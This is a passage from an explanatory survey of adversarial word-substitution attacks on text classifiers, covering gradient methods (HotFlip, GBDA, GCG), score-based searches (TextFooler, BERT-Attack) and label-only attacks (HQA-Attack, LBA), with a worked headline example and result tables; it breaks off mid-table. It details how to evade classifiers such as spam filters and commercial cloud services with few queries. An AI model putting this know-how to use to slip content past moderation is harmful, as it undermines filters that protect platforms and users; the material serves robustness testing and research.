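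Character-level models are fragile because they compute a vector for any string of letters, including misspellings. Changing one letter turned "local" into "loral", whose nearest neighbour in the model was "moral". A model that reads whole words would treat "loral" as an unknown word, so it would lose the evidence from "local" without gaining misleading evidence.

When Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted the attack to whole words, it rarely succeeded. They required the old and new words to have the same part of speech and an embedding similarity of at least 0.8, and they ruled out changes to very common words. Under these rules, they found adversarial texts with one or two swaps for just 2% of the correctly classified film-review sentences in their test set. The gradient could still rank the swaps, but the rules left few good ones. Li and colleagues also had trouble finding substitutes that met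 their similarity constraint on AG News, which made their search much slower than on film reviews. They dropped the constraint, reasoning that one swap in such a long text was unlikely to change its meaning, but that argument is much weaker for an attack that replaces nine words.

The estimate has outlasted the models of 2017. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) notes that researchers have used HotFlip to construct passages that rank highly in search systems. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses the same formula defensively, to pick the token changes in a model's written reasoning that most harm a copy trained on it. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which most current language models read text.)

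### Where the linear estimate fails

The invented classifier is simple enough for the error to be calculated exactly. Its loss on a business story with total s is ln(1 + e^(−s)). This is 0.087 for the original headline, and the label changes when the loss passes ln 2, or 0.693. At the original headline, the loss rises at a rate of about 0.083 for each unit the total falls.

| Swaps made | Loss predicted from the first gradient | True loss |
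|---|---|---|
| profit | 0.178 | 0.241 |
| profit, shares, bank | 0.295 | 0.744 |
| all four | 0.320 | 0.913 |

An attacker who trusted the prediction would conclude that even four swaps leave the label unchanged, when three are enough to change it. The loss curves upwards as the total falls, so a straight line drawn at the starting point underestimates the increase. The ranking of the swaps is still correct, because the same factor of 0.083 multiplies all of them. An attacker who used the gradient of the total instead of the loss would make no error, since the total is linear in the words.

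The ranking can also be wrong for neural networks, which have no such easy fix. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, give two reasons. Many networks contain units that switch abruptly between "off" and "on", so the slope at the current text may not hold a short distance away. Synonyms can also have embeddings that lie far apart. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which uses gradients to look for tokens that language models handle badly, also attributes its prediction errors to distance between embeddings and restricts each step to nearby tokens. An attacker who needs a synonym may not have one nearby. The usual remedy is the re-check in step 3. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) calls the approximation imperfect and computes the true loss for the 50 top-ranked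 candidates at each position.

Re-checking single swaps can still miss swaps that only work together. Suppose a classifier labels a story business if it contains either "profit" or "shares". If a story contains both, replacing one word doesn't change the label, so each swap looks useless on its own. News stories often have this redundancy. Lei and colleagues proved that finding the best combination of swaps is NP-hard in general. They also proved that greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score for the same number of changes, if each swap helps less the more swaps the attacker has already made. The classifier in the example doesn't meet this condition. Lei and colleagues showed that two simplified types of neural network do, but that doesn't guarantee that deployed classifiers will.

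Their own attack uses the gradient only to choose which words to replace, based on its size at each word. It then chooses the replacements using the classifier's actual output. Because it selects several words in each round and tries their replacements together, it can find pairs of replacements that work only in combination.

Skipping the later gradients also weakens an attack. To produce training examples quickly, Ebrahimi and colleagues computed one gradient per story and made all the top-ranked changes at once. Training on these examples lowered the success rate of the full beam search from 98.16% to 69.32%. The researchers attribute much of the model's remaining vulnerability to the weaker search used in training.

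### Optimising a distribution over words

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), a different group from the one behind LBA, describe an attack called GBDA in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*. GBDA gives each position in the text a probability for every token in the vocabulary, rather than choosing swaps one by one. At the start, nearly all the probability is on the original token. In the invented headline, the third token might start as almost entirely "lifts" and later become 60% "lifts" and 40% "raises". Because probabilities, unlike words, can change by small amounts, the attacker can follow the gradient in small steps, as with the pixels of an image.

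Gradients cannot pass through a random draw of a single token from these probabilities, so GBDA instead gives the classifier a blend of token embeddings, weighted by probability. Using a technique called Gumbel-softmax, it adds random noise before computing the blend and uses a "temperature" setting to keep the result close to a single token. A blend of "lifts" and "raises" is not a word, but the classifier can still process it, which lets GBDA compute a gradient.

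The attack then minimises a sum of three terms:

- The adversarial term is the target's margin plus a safety allowance, and it reaches zero once a wrong topic leads by that allowance.
- The fluency term is high when a language model finds the sequence of tokens improbable.
- The similarity term compares the original and the new text token by token, using embeddings that depend on context, and gives more weight to rare tokens.

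Two weights set how much fluency and similarity matter relative to fooling the classifier. After 100 steps, GBDA draws complete texts from the probabilities and runs the classifier on each, stopping at the first text the classifier gets wrong or after 100 draws. It needs this check because fooling the classifier with blends of words doesn't guarantee fooling it with real words. Converting a successful token sequence to text can also change the sequence, because the classifier may split the text into different tokens. Such changes affected about 2% of tokens and rarely undid the attack, and the published results already account for them.

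GBDA was tested on 1,000 texts per data set, including AG News and DBPedia, a collection of encyclopedia articles sorted by category.

| Data set | Target classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | BERT | 95.1% | 2.5% | 0.82 |
| AG News | GPT-2 | 94.8% | 6.6% | 0.90 |
| AG News | XLM | 94.4% | 5.4% | 0.87 |
| DBPedia | BERT | 99.2% | 7.1% | 0.80 |
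| DBPedia | GPT-2 | 99.2% | 5.2% | 0.91 |
| DBPedia | XLM | 99.1% | 7.6% | 0.80 |

GBDA succeeded about 97% of the time against BERT on AG News. Three attacks that use only the model's confidence scores reduced the same classifier's accuracy to between 10.6% and 13.0%. The comparison is rough because the attacks used different constraints, but it suggests that access to the weights helps less than one might expect when an attacker already has the scores. GBDA took about 20 seconds per text, similar to the best of the three.

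The similarity scores are weaker evidence of preserved meaning than they appear, because Chiang and Lee's random word swaps also mostly stayed above 0.80 on this kind of check. One published example turns accession talks between the European Commission and Turkey into talks between the "eurozone Union" and "Barcelona". The label changes from world news to business. A reader would probably still choose world news, but the story is no longer true. In another example, a report on worldwide PC sales moves from science to business after "computers" becomes "consumers", though many readers would have filed the original under business. Without the fluency term, the texts are worse and contain fragments such as "accessrage negotiations".

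GBDA can replace tokens but can't add or delete them, which rules out most paraphrases. *SPARTA* (2025), a study of models that find objects in images from written instructions, still adapts GBDA's three terms as its baseline for an attacker with the weights. Attackers can also try texts drawn from one model's distribution on another model, so GBDA is useful to an attacker who has made their own copy of the target.

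### Whether a larger model helps

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model a hundred times larger than BERT would withstand these attacks. It used two families of language models from before 2025, turned into classifiers by replacing the output layer. The Pythia classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and the Qwen2.5 classifiers from 0.5 to 14 billion. Of the six tasks, the closest to news classification was spam detection, on which every model was at least 98% accurate before the attack.

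The attack, GCG, descends from HotFlip. It appends ten arbitrary tokens to the text and improves them over several rounds. In each round it uses the gradient to find promising replacements, runs the classifier on 128 of them and keeps the best. The original text stays intact, so a reader can still tell its topic, but the ending is obvious gibberish. One harmless email about a failed download ended with "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched" and more unrelated words. These results therefore matter most when the attacker doesn't need the text to read naturally.

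Larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the success rate was higher against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On a task of identifying the longer of two words, size made no difference. The larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews, but not on spam. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), which doesn't focus on gradient attacks, also found no consistent pattern. Average attack success fell with size in BERT and RoBERTa but rose in GPT-2, and stayed between 42% and 47% overall.

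More computation helped the attacker much more reliably. The success rate rose smoothly with the amount of computation used, across models and tasks. On spam, an attack succeeded half the time using about a millionth of the computation used to pretrain a Pythia model. Larger models take more computation to attack, simply because each pass through them takes more, but the owner also needs that extra computation for every text they classify.

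Model size has a clearer benefit when the owner also trains the classifier on adversarial texts. Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer such texts to reach a given robustness, but more computation. Larger models also resisted attacks better than smaller ones when the attacker inserted the gibberish near the end of the text instead of appending it. No model reliably withstood gibberish at the beginning. At every size tested, an attacker who doubled their computation gained more than an owner who doubled theirs. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that it could eventually reverse, though the trend would have to continue well beyond the sizes they tested.

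## Searching with confidence scores

An attacker without the weights can't compute a gradient, but can measure the effect of a change by submitting the altered text and checking whether the classifier's confidence in the correct topic drops. Testing every combination of substitutes would take far too many queries. Most attacks therefore first find the words the classifier relies on most, then try substitutes for those words in order of importance until the label changes.

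### The invented headline with scores

The classifier gives the original headline, "Bank profit lifts shares in third quarter", a confidence of 0.917. The attacker then submits seven versions, each missing a different word, and measures that word's importance by the fall in confidence.

| Deleted word | Confidence | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| shares | 0.690 | 0.227 |
| profit | 0.731 | 0.186 |
| bank | 0.818 | 0.099 |
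| quarter | 0.870 | 0.047 |
| lifts, in, third | 0.917 | 0 |

The attack then makes the swaps in the order of the table. Replacing "shares" with "stock" lowers the confidence to 0.818, replacing "profit" with "earnings" lowers it to 0.599, and replacing "bank" with "lender" lowers it to 0.475, which changes the label. The attack has used 11 queries: one for the original, seven for the deletions and three for the swaps. It ends with the same text that the attacker with the weights found without any queries. It also needs confidence scores precise enough to show a drop of a few hundredths.

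Three of the deletions were wasted, because "lifts", "in" and "third" have no permitted substitutes. An attacker who checked this first would have needed only eight queries.

Deletion ranks "shares" above "profit" because it ignores what each substitute still contributes. This made no difference here, since the attack needed all three swaps. If the bias were −3.4 instead of −2.0, the total would start at 1.0, and swapping "profit" alone would change the label. An attacker following the deletion ranking would still swap "shares" first, which would lower the total only to 0.1, and would then need a second swap. PWWS, the WordNet attack that Chiang and Lee examined, reduces this problem by also considering how much each word's best substitute lowers the confidence, but measuring this takes more queries.

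### TextFooler

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, the standard version of this search. It ranks words by deletion, as in the example, but if deleting a word changes the label, it adds the rise in the new label's confidence to the fall in the old one's. With only two labels, the rise equals the fall, so the word's importance score doubles. TextFooler then removes very common words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, after using a query on each.

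For each remaining word, starting with the most important, TextFooler does the following:

1. It takes up to 50 nearest neighbours of the word from a set of word vectors built for finding synonyms, and keeps those with a cosine similarity above 0.7.
2. It discards substitutes that are a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining substitute into the text and discards the versions that a sentence encoder rates as too dissimilar.
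4. It submits the rest to the target. If any of them change the label, it returns the one most similar to the original text and stops. Otherwise it keeps the version with the lowest confidence in the correct topic, provided this is an improvement, and moves on to the next word.

The attack fails if it runs out of words. The first three steps run on the attacker's own machine and use no queries. Testers should state their thresholds, because versions of TextFooler use different ones. Jin and colleagues give 0.7 for the word vectors, while Morris and colleagues started from 0.5 when they tightened the attack.

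A filter can raise or lower the query count. When Jin and colleagues removed the sentence filter in tests on short film reviews, the mean number of queries fell from 166 to 131 because the attack could use more damaging substitutes.

### Substitutes from a language model

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) keeps the two stages but changes where the substitutes come from. It ranks words by replacing each one with a placeholder instead of deleting it. For substitutes, it uses BERT in its original role as a masked language model, which predicts the words that could appear at a given position.

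The attack generates candidates on the attacker's machine by showing BERT the complete text, including the word it wants to replace. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well, but leaving "cat" visible draws the predictions towards related words. Because no word is hidden, BERT also needs to run only once to produce candidates for every position. Rare words take more work because BERT splits them into pieces. With 50 predictions for each piece, a three-piece word has 125,000 possible replacements, which the attack ranks by perplexity.

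These substitutes suit the context better than entries from a fixed list of synonyms, but they may not mean the same thing as the original word. BERT doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms, and Li and colleagues filtered out antonyms only for sentiment tasks. In the invented headline, "lifts" could become "cuts", which would reverse the meaning of the story but keep its topic as business.

### Searching with a population

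TextFooler and BERT-Attack are both greedy, meaning they don't reconsider a swap once they have made it. Like gradient attacks, they can also miss redundant words. If a story contains both "profit" and "shares" and either is enough for the business label, ranking words by deletion puts both at the bottom.

Population search keeps many altered texts at once. A genetic attack scores every text in the population and picks parents, favouring those with the lowest confidence score for the correct topic. It builds new texts by taking each word from one parent or the other, then swaps more words in them. If one parent contains "earnings" and the other "stock", a new text can contain both. Particle-swarm search changes a few words of each text at a time, bringing it closer to its own best version so far and to the best version in the whole population, and also makes some random changes.

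Such searches can find combinations that a greedy attack misses, but they use queries on every member of the population in every round. The team behind the label-only attack measured the difference on film reviews in a later paper. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, compared population searches with a greedy attack of their own and gave both sides the same permitted changes. Against BERT, particle-swarm search succeeded on 99.0% of reviews with an average of 81,351 queries, and the greedy attack on 97.4% with 737. The extra 1.6 points took 110 times as many queries. A genetic attack did worse on both counts, succeeding on 66.3% with 7,945 queries against 71.1% with 379. (The greedy attack's own figures differ because each comparison used its rival's set of substitutes.)

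### Results on AG News

Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler against a convolutional network, a recurrent network and BERT, all current classifiers in 2019. Li and colleagues added BERT-Attack and a genetic attack from 2018.

| Attack | Target classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Convolutional | 91.5% | 1.5% | 15.2% | 228 |
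| TextFooler | Recurrent | 91.3% | 3.8% | 18.6% | 273 |
| TextFooler | BERT | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| BERT-Attack | BERT | 94.2% | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |
| Genetic | BERT | 94.2% | 51% | 16.9% | 3,495 |

BERT is harder to fool than the two older networks, but the attacks still succeed on almost nine in ten of the stories it classifies correctly. The genetic attack ran under different constraints from the others, so its lower success rate doesn't show that its search is worse. All of these figures come from attacks that used the loose checks on meaning that Morris and colleagues criticised.

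The query counts follow from the steps of the search. If a text has n words, the attack tries substitutes for k of them, and c substitutes per word survive the filters on average, then

queries ≈ 1 + n + k × c.

An average AG News story has 43 words, so testing the original and each deletion takes 44 queries. TextFooler used its other 313 queries against BERT to test substitutes. It changed 22% of the words, or about 9.5, so it used 33 of these queries per changed word. That overstates c, because the attack also tests substitutes for words it leaves unchanged. On film reviews of 215 words, the same calculation gives 70 queries per changed word, although TextFooler considers at most 50 substitutes for each word. For BERT-Attack on AG News, the figure is about 26. BERT-Attack changes fewer words and stops at the first substitute that changes the label, while TextFooler tests all the substitutes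 for that word so that it can return the most similar text.

At worst, if all 43 words had 50 usable substitutes and none changed the label, TextFooler would make 2,194 queries. The number of queries grows only in proportion to the text's length, unlike the number of possible texts. Jin and colleagues measured two to eight queries per word, with fewer per word on longer texts. News articles of 885 words took an average of 4,403 queries against BERT.

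Those articles came from a data set for detecting fake news. The attack easily made the classifier call a real article fake, but rarely made it call a fake article real. Someone testing a yes-or-no topic classifier should therefore report the two directions separately. A gambling promoter only needs to get posts out of the gambling category, and an average over both directions could hide how easy that is.

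### What the ranking contributes

To test whether the first stage justified its queries, Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words on AG News but chose them at random. BERT's accuracy fell only to 80.8%, compared with 12.5% when the attack chose them by rank.

That test limited how many words the random search could change. Maheshwary and colleagues set no such limit when they replaced words in film reviews in random order, using PWWS's substitutes. The random search succeeded 90.5% of the time, against 96.4% for their full method, and used fewer queries (508 against 563), but it changed 13.3% of the words instead of 7.5%. Ranking seems to matter mostly for limiting the number of changes, at least on long reviews, so an attacker whose readers will tolerate clumsy text could skip it.

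They also object to measuring a word's importance by deleting it. Deletion can leave a broken sentence, and confidence may fall because of that damage rather than because the word is missing. They suggest ranking words by what happens when a synonym replaces them.

### Finding adversarial texts with fewer queries

TextFooler uses only 44 of its 357 queries on AG News for the original text and the deletions that rank its words, so an equally good ranking that needed no queries would save about 12%. Hossam, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Explain2Attack*, tried to get such a ranking from a substitute model. They trained two networks together on public reviews similar to the target's. The first picks a few words from each text and the second predicts the label from those words alone, so the first learns which words indicate the label. The attacker ranks words by the first network's scores and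 queries the target only to test replacement words.

With a substitute trained on Yelp, the mean number of queries needed against a BERT classifier of film reviews fell by 11%, from 980.5 to 873.5. The reviews averaged 215 words, so the net saving was only about half of the deletion queries. The substitute's word ranking was less accurate, so the attack had to change 22 words on average instead of 18.7, and the queries for these extra changes offset the rest of the saving. On reviews of about 20 words, the attack saved nothing (184 queries against 182). An attacker could train a similar model on public news stories, but Hossam and colleagues tested only sentiment classifiers.

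Attackers can save more queries by learning from earlier attacks on the same target. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (Li and Yang, 2022) records every query and whether it changed the label, then trains a logistic regression to predict success from the words in the text. The attack uses the regression's coefficients to rank the words in the next text. If a swap lowered the confidence sharply, the attack also takes the direction from the original word to its substitute in the space of word vectors, and tries substitutes for the next word that lie in a similar direction. It submits only about 30 of the 100 nearest neighbours.

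On AG News, this cut TextFooler's queries from 357 to 188 and left accuracy under attack almost unchanged at 12.2%, but it raised the share of changed words from 22.0% to 26.6%. The reworked genetic attack needed 177 queries instead of 3,495 and reduced the classifier's accuracy to 21.5% instead of 51%. Li and Yang claim a 3- to 30-fold reduction in queries, but the larger figures all come from the genetic attack. For the greedy search, the reduction was 1.8- to 2.8-fold across their three data sets.

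The new ranking accounted for most of the reduction in queries. On film reviews, it cut the greedy search from 1,134 queries to 430 without the word vectors. That saved 704 queries, far more than the 215 or so deletion queries the ranking replaced, so it must also have steered the search away from words whose substitutes don't help. These averages come from attacking 1,000 texts in a row, and an attacker with a single text to disguise has no earlier queries to learn from.

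Maheshwary and colleagues rank words by the effect of their substitutes without submitting every substitute. For each word, they build a version of the text with each permitted substitute, turn each version into a vector with a sentence encoder, and record which side of each of five random planes the vector falls on. Versions that fall on the same side of all five planes form a group, so there are at most 32 groups. Versions in the same group are probably similar, so the attack submits only one from each group and takes the largest fall in confidence as the word's score. It then multiplies this score by the attention that a model trained on other reviews gives the word.

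They report 75% fewer queries on average, but that average includes comparisons with population search. Compared with TextFooler, the reduction was 12% to 39%, depending on the data set and target classifier. None of the data sets was for topic classification.

#### Splitting the text

*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) builds on the two-stage search, but looks for important words by removing whole stretches of text. The simplest version removes each half of the text in turn, keeps the half whose removal lowers the classifier's confidence more, and repeats the process on that half until a single word is left.

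On the invented headline, removing "Bank profit lifts shares" lowers the confidence to 0.182, and removing "in third quarter" lowers it to 0.870, so the search continues in the first part. Within that part, removing "Bank profit" leaves 0.525 and removing "lifts shares" leaves 0.690. The search then splits "Bank profit" and selects "profit" after six deletion queries in total. It misses "shares", the most important word by deletion, because "shares" was paired with "lifts", which carries no weight. Deleting the words one at a time would have taken seven queries and ranked them all.

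Their hybrid method splits the text into three parts at a time and switches to single words once a part is no longer than a tenth of the text. On AG News, it used 2% to 12% fewer queries than word-by-word deletion, depending on the target, but its success rate was about one percentage point lower. Against Llama 3, a language model from 2024, the mean fell only from 155 queries to 152. The reported saving of up to 25.82% comes from longer texts and a comparison with a less efficient method. In their example, on film reviews, the hybrid method needed 362 queries and the halving method 484. Word-by-word deletion needed 425, so the saving over that method was 15%.

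Belde and colleagues also ran two older attacks, PWWS and CLARE, on AG News. CLARE takes its changes from a language model. The target in these figures is DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and the query counts include only successful attacks.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 62% | 338 | 20% |
| CLARE | 97% | 8,113 | 8% |
| Hybrid, three parts | 72% | 138 | 28% |

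The attack that uses the fewest queries makes the most changes. A tester who runs only attacks that use few queries will therefore underestimate how often an attacker with thousands of queries can succeed, and overestimate how much of the text that attacker would change.

#### Preparing the swaps in advance

Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) used the fewest queries in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*. They did most of the search before the attack, by running a modified TextFooler on many film reviews and recording which swaps changed the label. They then scored each swap by how far it lowered the confidence, how often it had worked, how much weight a simplified model of the classifier gave it, and how much it changed the meaning. During the attack, their program looks up the best swaps for the words in the text and applies them in order of score until the label changes or it has tried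 30. It then undoes any unnecessary swaps.

The attack succeeded on 99.70% of texts with an average of 27.49 queries, about 30% fewer than TextFooler, its closest competitor. That means TextFooler averaged only about 39 queries in this comparison, but it never averaged fewer than 120 in Jin and colleagues' text classification tests, so the 30% saving is more informative than the query count itself.

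The average also leaves out the preparation. Enhos and colleagues estimate that scoring a full dictionary of about 250,000 swaps takes under an hour on one high-end graphics processor. That is practical for an attacker who can run the classifier, but one with only query access would have to send all those texts to the target. For that case, Enhos and colleagues also collected swaps from a similar model and used them against the target.

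They tested only positive and negative reviews, and needed a separate dictionary for each direction. Replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" helps to turn a positive review negative, but replacing "brainy" with "brilliant" does little to turn a negative review positive. The best swaps in one direction had only about a 5% overlap with the reversed swaps from the other. A version for AG News would need at least four dictionaries, one for each topic an attacker might want to move a story out of. It would probably also need more queries per text, since their attack usually changes fewer than five words, while TextFooler had to change nine or ten in an average news story.

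## Searching with labels alone

An attacker who sees only the chosen topic learns very little from deleting words one at a time. Deleting "shares" from the invented headline lowers the confidence from 0.917 to 0.690, but the attacker sees "business" both times. The other six deletions also return "business", so after seven queries the attacker knows only that no single deletion changes the label. Substituting one word at a time works no better, because even the most damaging swap leaves the confidence at 0.786. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues point out in *LimeAttack* (2024) that deleting one word rarely changes the label, so ranking words this way is useless without scores.

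An attacker learns more from a label when the text is close to the boundary, where changing a single word can change the label. Most label-only attacks therefore begin on the wrong side of the boundary. The attacker replaces words at random until the classifier gets the topic wrong, then moves the text back towards the original while the classifier still gets it wrong. Lowd and Meek's 2005 attack on spam filters was similar, but started from an unrelated message that passed the filter instead of a garbled version of the spam.

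An attacker who sees only labels tries to make a misclassified text more similar to the original, whereas an attacker with scores tries to lower the classifier's confidence while keeping similarity within a limit. The attacker with only labels can compute similarity on their own machine, and queries the classifier only to check that the label is still wrong.

### The invented headline with labels

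The attacker makes all four permitted swaps and submits "Lender earnings lifts stock in third period". The confidence is 0.401, so the classifier returns "not business". The attacker then tries restoring each original word while keeping the other three swaps.

| Word restored | Confidence (hidden from the attacker) | Label returned | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| bank | 0.525 | Business | Keep the swap |
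| profit | 0.668 | Business | Keep the swap |
| shares | 0.622 | Business | Keep the swap |
| quarter | 0.475 | Not business | Restore the word |

The attacker restores "quarter" and ends up with the same three swaps as the attackers who had the weights or the scores. Restoring any other word would undo the attack. The attacker doesn't need to test this, because the classifier adds up the words' weights. If restoring "bank" brings the business label back while "quarter" is still swapped, it will also do so after "quarter" is restored. In a neural network, the effect of a word can depend on the words around it, so a careful attacker would check again.

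The label-only attack takes six queries: one for the original, one for the text with four swaps and four for the restorations. The attack with scores takes 11, or eight if it skips words with no substitutes.

This case is easy because each word has only one substitute, and every substitute lowers the total. The attacker knows in advance that making all four swaps lowers it the most, and that no other combination will work if this one fails. With 50 substitutes per word, a randomly chosen substitute might barely lower the total, or might even raise it. After restoring as many of the original words as possible, the attacker would also have to check whether closer synonyms could replace the remaining substitutes. Label-only attacks differ mainly in how they search for these synonyms.

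### Genetic search

The attack by Maheshwary and colleagues picks 30% of the positions at random and replaces the words there one by one with random synonyms, stopping as soon as the label changes. This would fail on the invented seven-word headline, because 30% allows only two swaps and no two swaps would change the label.

If the classifier mislabels the starting text, the attack tests which original words it can restore, each on its own, while the label stays wrong. It restores these words in order of how much each improves similarity to the original text, until the correct label returns, and then undoes the last restoration. For each word still swapped, it tries the original word again and then up to 50 synonyms, and keeps the text most similar to the original that the classifier still mislabels. It then combines pairs of these texts, discards any result that is labeled correctly or is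 less similar than the best so far, and repeats for up to 100 rounds.

Improving one swap can take 51 queries, so a text with ten swaps may need 510 before the attack combines anything. Without a limit on queries, however, the attack did better on AG News than TextFooler, which sees scores. It reduced BERT's accuracy to 5.8% and changed 12.2% of the words, while TextFooler reduced accuracy to 12.5% and changed 22.0%. On Yahoo Answers, a set of questions and answers in ten topics, the label-only attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 79.1% to 8.0% by changing 4.5% of the words. In one example, replacing "computer" with "machinery" changed the predicted topic of a question about antivirus software from technology to music. The averages make the attack look somewhat better than it is, because Maheshwary and colleagues left out adversarial texts with more than 25% of their words changed.

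Restoring original words accounted for most of the reduction in changed words. On long film reviews, the random start changed 20.1% of the words. Restoration alone cut this to 6.0%, and adding the genetic search cut it to 3.1%.

### Estimating a gradient without scores

A population is expensive to maintain, so Ye, Miao and colleagues, in *TextHoaxer* (2022), work on a single text. They represent its changes as a matrix with one row per word. Each row holds the embedding of the substitute minus the embedding of the original word, so an unchanged word has a row of zeros. The attack improves the matrix by repeating these steps:

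1. It adds a small amount of random noise to the matrix.
2. It converts each row back into a word by choosing the permitted synonym with the nearest embedding.
3. Starting from the original text, it inserts these words, those with the largest rows first, until the classifier gets the label wrong.
4. It measures whether the new text is more or less similar to the original than the previous one was. If it is more similar, the attack moves the matrix in the direction of the noise. If it is less similar, the attack moves it the opposite way.

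This yields an estimated gradient of the similarity. It does not measure how the classifier's confidence changes, because the attack uses the labels only to check that each text is still misclassified. Two penalties keep the substitutes close to the original words and the number of changes small.

*LeapAttack* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) also uses gradients. It moves the text towards the decision boundary, estimates a gradient from random samples, chooses words that follow the gradient and repeats these steps.

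With a budget of 1,000 queries against BERT on AG News, TextHoaxer changed 15.8% of the words and the genetic attack 17.8%. Ye, Miao and colleagues also ran TextFooler and three other score-based attacks from the same random start with only labels. These changed 17.8% to 19.0% of the words, so at this budget the genetic search was hardly better than methods designed to use scores. Human readers ranked six versions of each text by similarity to the original and saw little difference. TextHoaxer and the genetic attack both had an average rank of 3.39, and TextFooler had 3.43.

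### Restoring words and choosing better synonyms

The genetic attack ranks the possible restorations once, but each one changes the text and so may change which word is best to restore next. *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) recalculates the ranking after every restoration and continues until no more words can be restored.

The attack then looks for a better synonym for each remaining swap. It draws five synonyms at random and keeps the one that makes the text most similar to the original while the label stays wrong. It compares this word with five of its own synonyms to estimate which direction in the embedding space increases the similarity. This comparison needs no queries because the attacker measures similarity on their own machine. Finally, the attack chooses the permitted synonym that is closest in angle to that direction and still fools the classifier. It can therefore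 skip many of the 50 synonyms that the genetic attack would test.

With 1,000 queries against BERT on AG News, HQA-Attack changed 11.0% of the words, while TextHoaxer changed 15.8% and LeapAttack changed 16.1%. Liu and colleagues also tested the parts of HQA-Attack separately against a convolutional network.

| Version of HQA-Attack | Words changed on AG News |
|---|---|
| Random start only | 43.5% |
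| Synonym search without restoring words | 16.5% |
| Restoring words, then choosing synonyms at random | 11.3% |
| Complete attack | 8.8% |

An attacker with 100 queries may use them all on careful restoration, before the synonym search begins. The random start changed about 19 of the 43 words in an average story. Restoring all 19 would take 19 queries if the first attempt in each round succeeded, and 190 if only the last one did.

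Liu and colleagues also attacked the language services of Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud, using 350 queries for each of 100 film reviews. HQA-Attack changed 7.1% of the words on Google's service and 6.2% on Alibaba's, almost the same as TextHoaxer. Liu and colleagues claim that most real services hide their scores, but Saxena (2020), in *TextDecepter*, notes that Google, Amazon and Microsoft returned them.

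### Learning which words matter

None of the attacks described so far ranks words by how much the classifier relies on them, as TextFooler does. Attackers can still get such a ranking from labels alone if they test texts near the decision boundary. Yu, Wang and colleagues found in *TextHacker* (2022) that swapping words in a text that already fools the classifier reveals their importance, because some of those swaps change the label.

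The attack called LBA, which Guo and colleagues published in 2026, uses past label changes in a similar way. They argue that the earlier attacks are too greedy, since a position that returns to its original word drops out of the search, even if changing it would have worked well in combination with other changes. LBA keeps every position from the random start available and samples among them:

1. It picks one of these positions at random and proposes a random synonym.
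2. It scores the resulting text without querying the classifier. The score multiplies an estimate of how much the position matters by a measure of quality, which combines similarity, the number of changed words, grammar and fluency.
3. It compares this score with that of the current text and decides at random whether to accept the proposal, with better proposals more likely to pass. It submits only accepted proposals to the classifier.
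4. If the classifier gets the label wrong, LBA adds the result to its record of which positions change the label. It then restores any words it can.

This is a version of Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a standard method for drawing samples from a distribution that is too complex to sample directly. The search sometimes accepts a worse text, which lets it leave a dead end. The score grows exponentially with the number of label changes recorded at a position, so three more label changes make a position count about 20 times as much.

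Guo and colleagues tested LBA on film-review sentences with and without the record. When LBA evaluated proposals only by quality, 22% of the texts it submitted fooled the classifier, and its final texts had 16.6% of their words changed. When it also used the record, 29% of submitted texts fooled the classifier, and the final texts had 14.0% of their words changed.

#### Ranking words before the search

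Zhu and colleagues' LimeAttack instead starts from the original text and ranks its words by hiding several at once. In the invented headline, the four words with substitutes form six pairs. Deleting "shares" and "profit" gives a total of −0.6, and deleting "shares" and "bank" gives −0.1, so both deletions change the label. Deleting any of the other four pairs leaves the label at "business". "Shares" appears in both pairs that change the label, "profit" and "bank" in one each, and "quarter" in neither. The six labels give almost the same ranking as the confidence scores, but with "profit" and "bank" tied.

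For longer texts, LimeAttack masks random sets of words, submits as many masked versions as the text has words, and fits a linear model that predicts the label from the words left visible. It then ranks the words by their coefficients in the linear model. With up to 1,000 queries against BERT on film-review sentences, the attack succeeded on 39.3% of texts with this ranking and 30.1% when it chose words at random.

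Saxena's attack submits each sentence separately, and then combinations of sentences, to find pieces of the text that barely keep the original label. Swaps that change the label of such a piece are good candidates for the whole text. For example, "Bank profit" alone has a total of 0.3 in the invented classifier, so swapping either word changes its label, even though neither swap changes the label of the full headline. The number of combinations can double with every extra sentence, which makes the method impractical for long articles. Short news items may have too few sentences for it to help much.

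### Label-only attacks on a fixed budget

Guo and colleagues compared LBA with four other label-only attacks on 500 AG News texts, with BERT as the target. They also included two similar score-based attacks, TextFooler and TextBugger. Every query counted towards the budget, including those for the random start.

| Attack | Sees | Success with 100 / 200 / 300 queries | Words changed with 100 / 200 / 300 queries |
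|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Scores | 16% / 36% / 56% | 6.3% / 10.2% / 14.4% |
| TextBugger | Scores | 24% / 46% / 57% | 7.6% / 13.3% / 16.8% |
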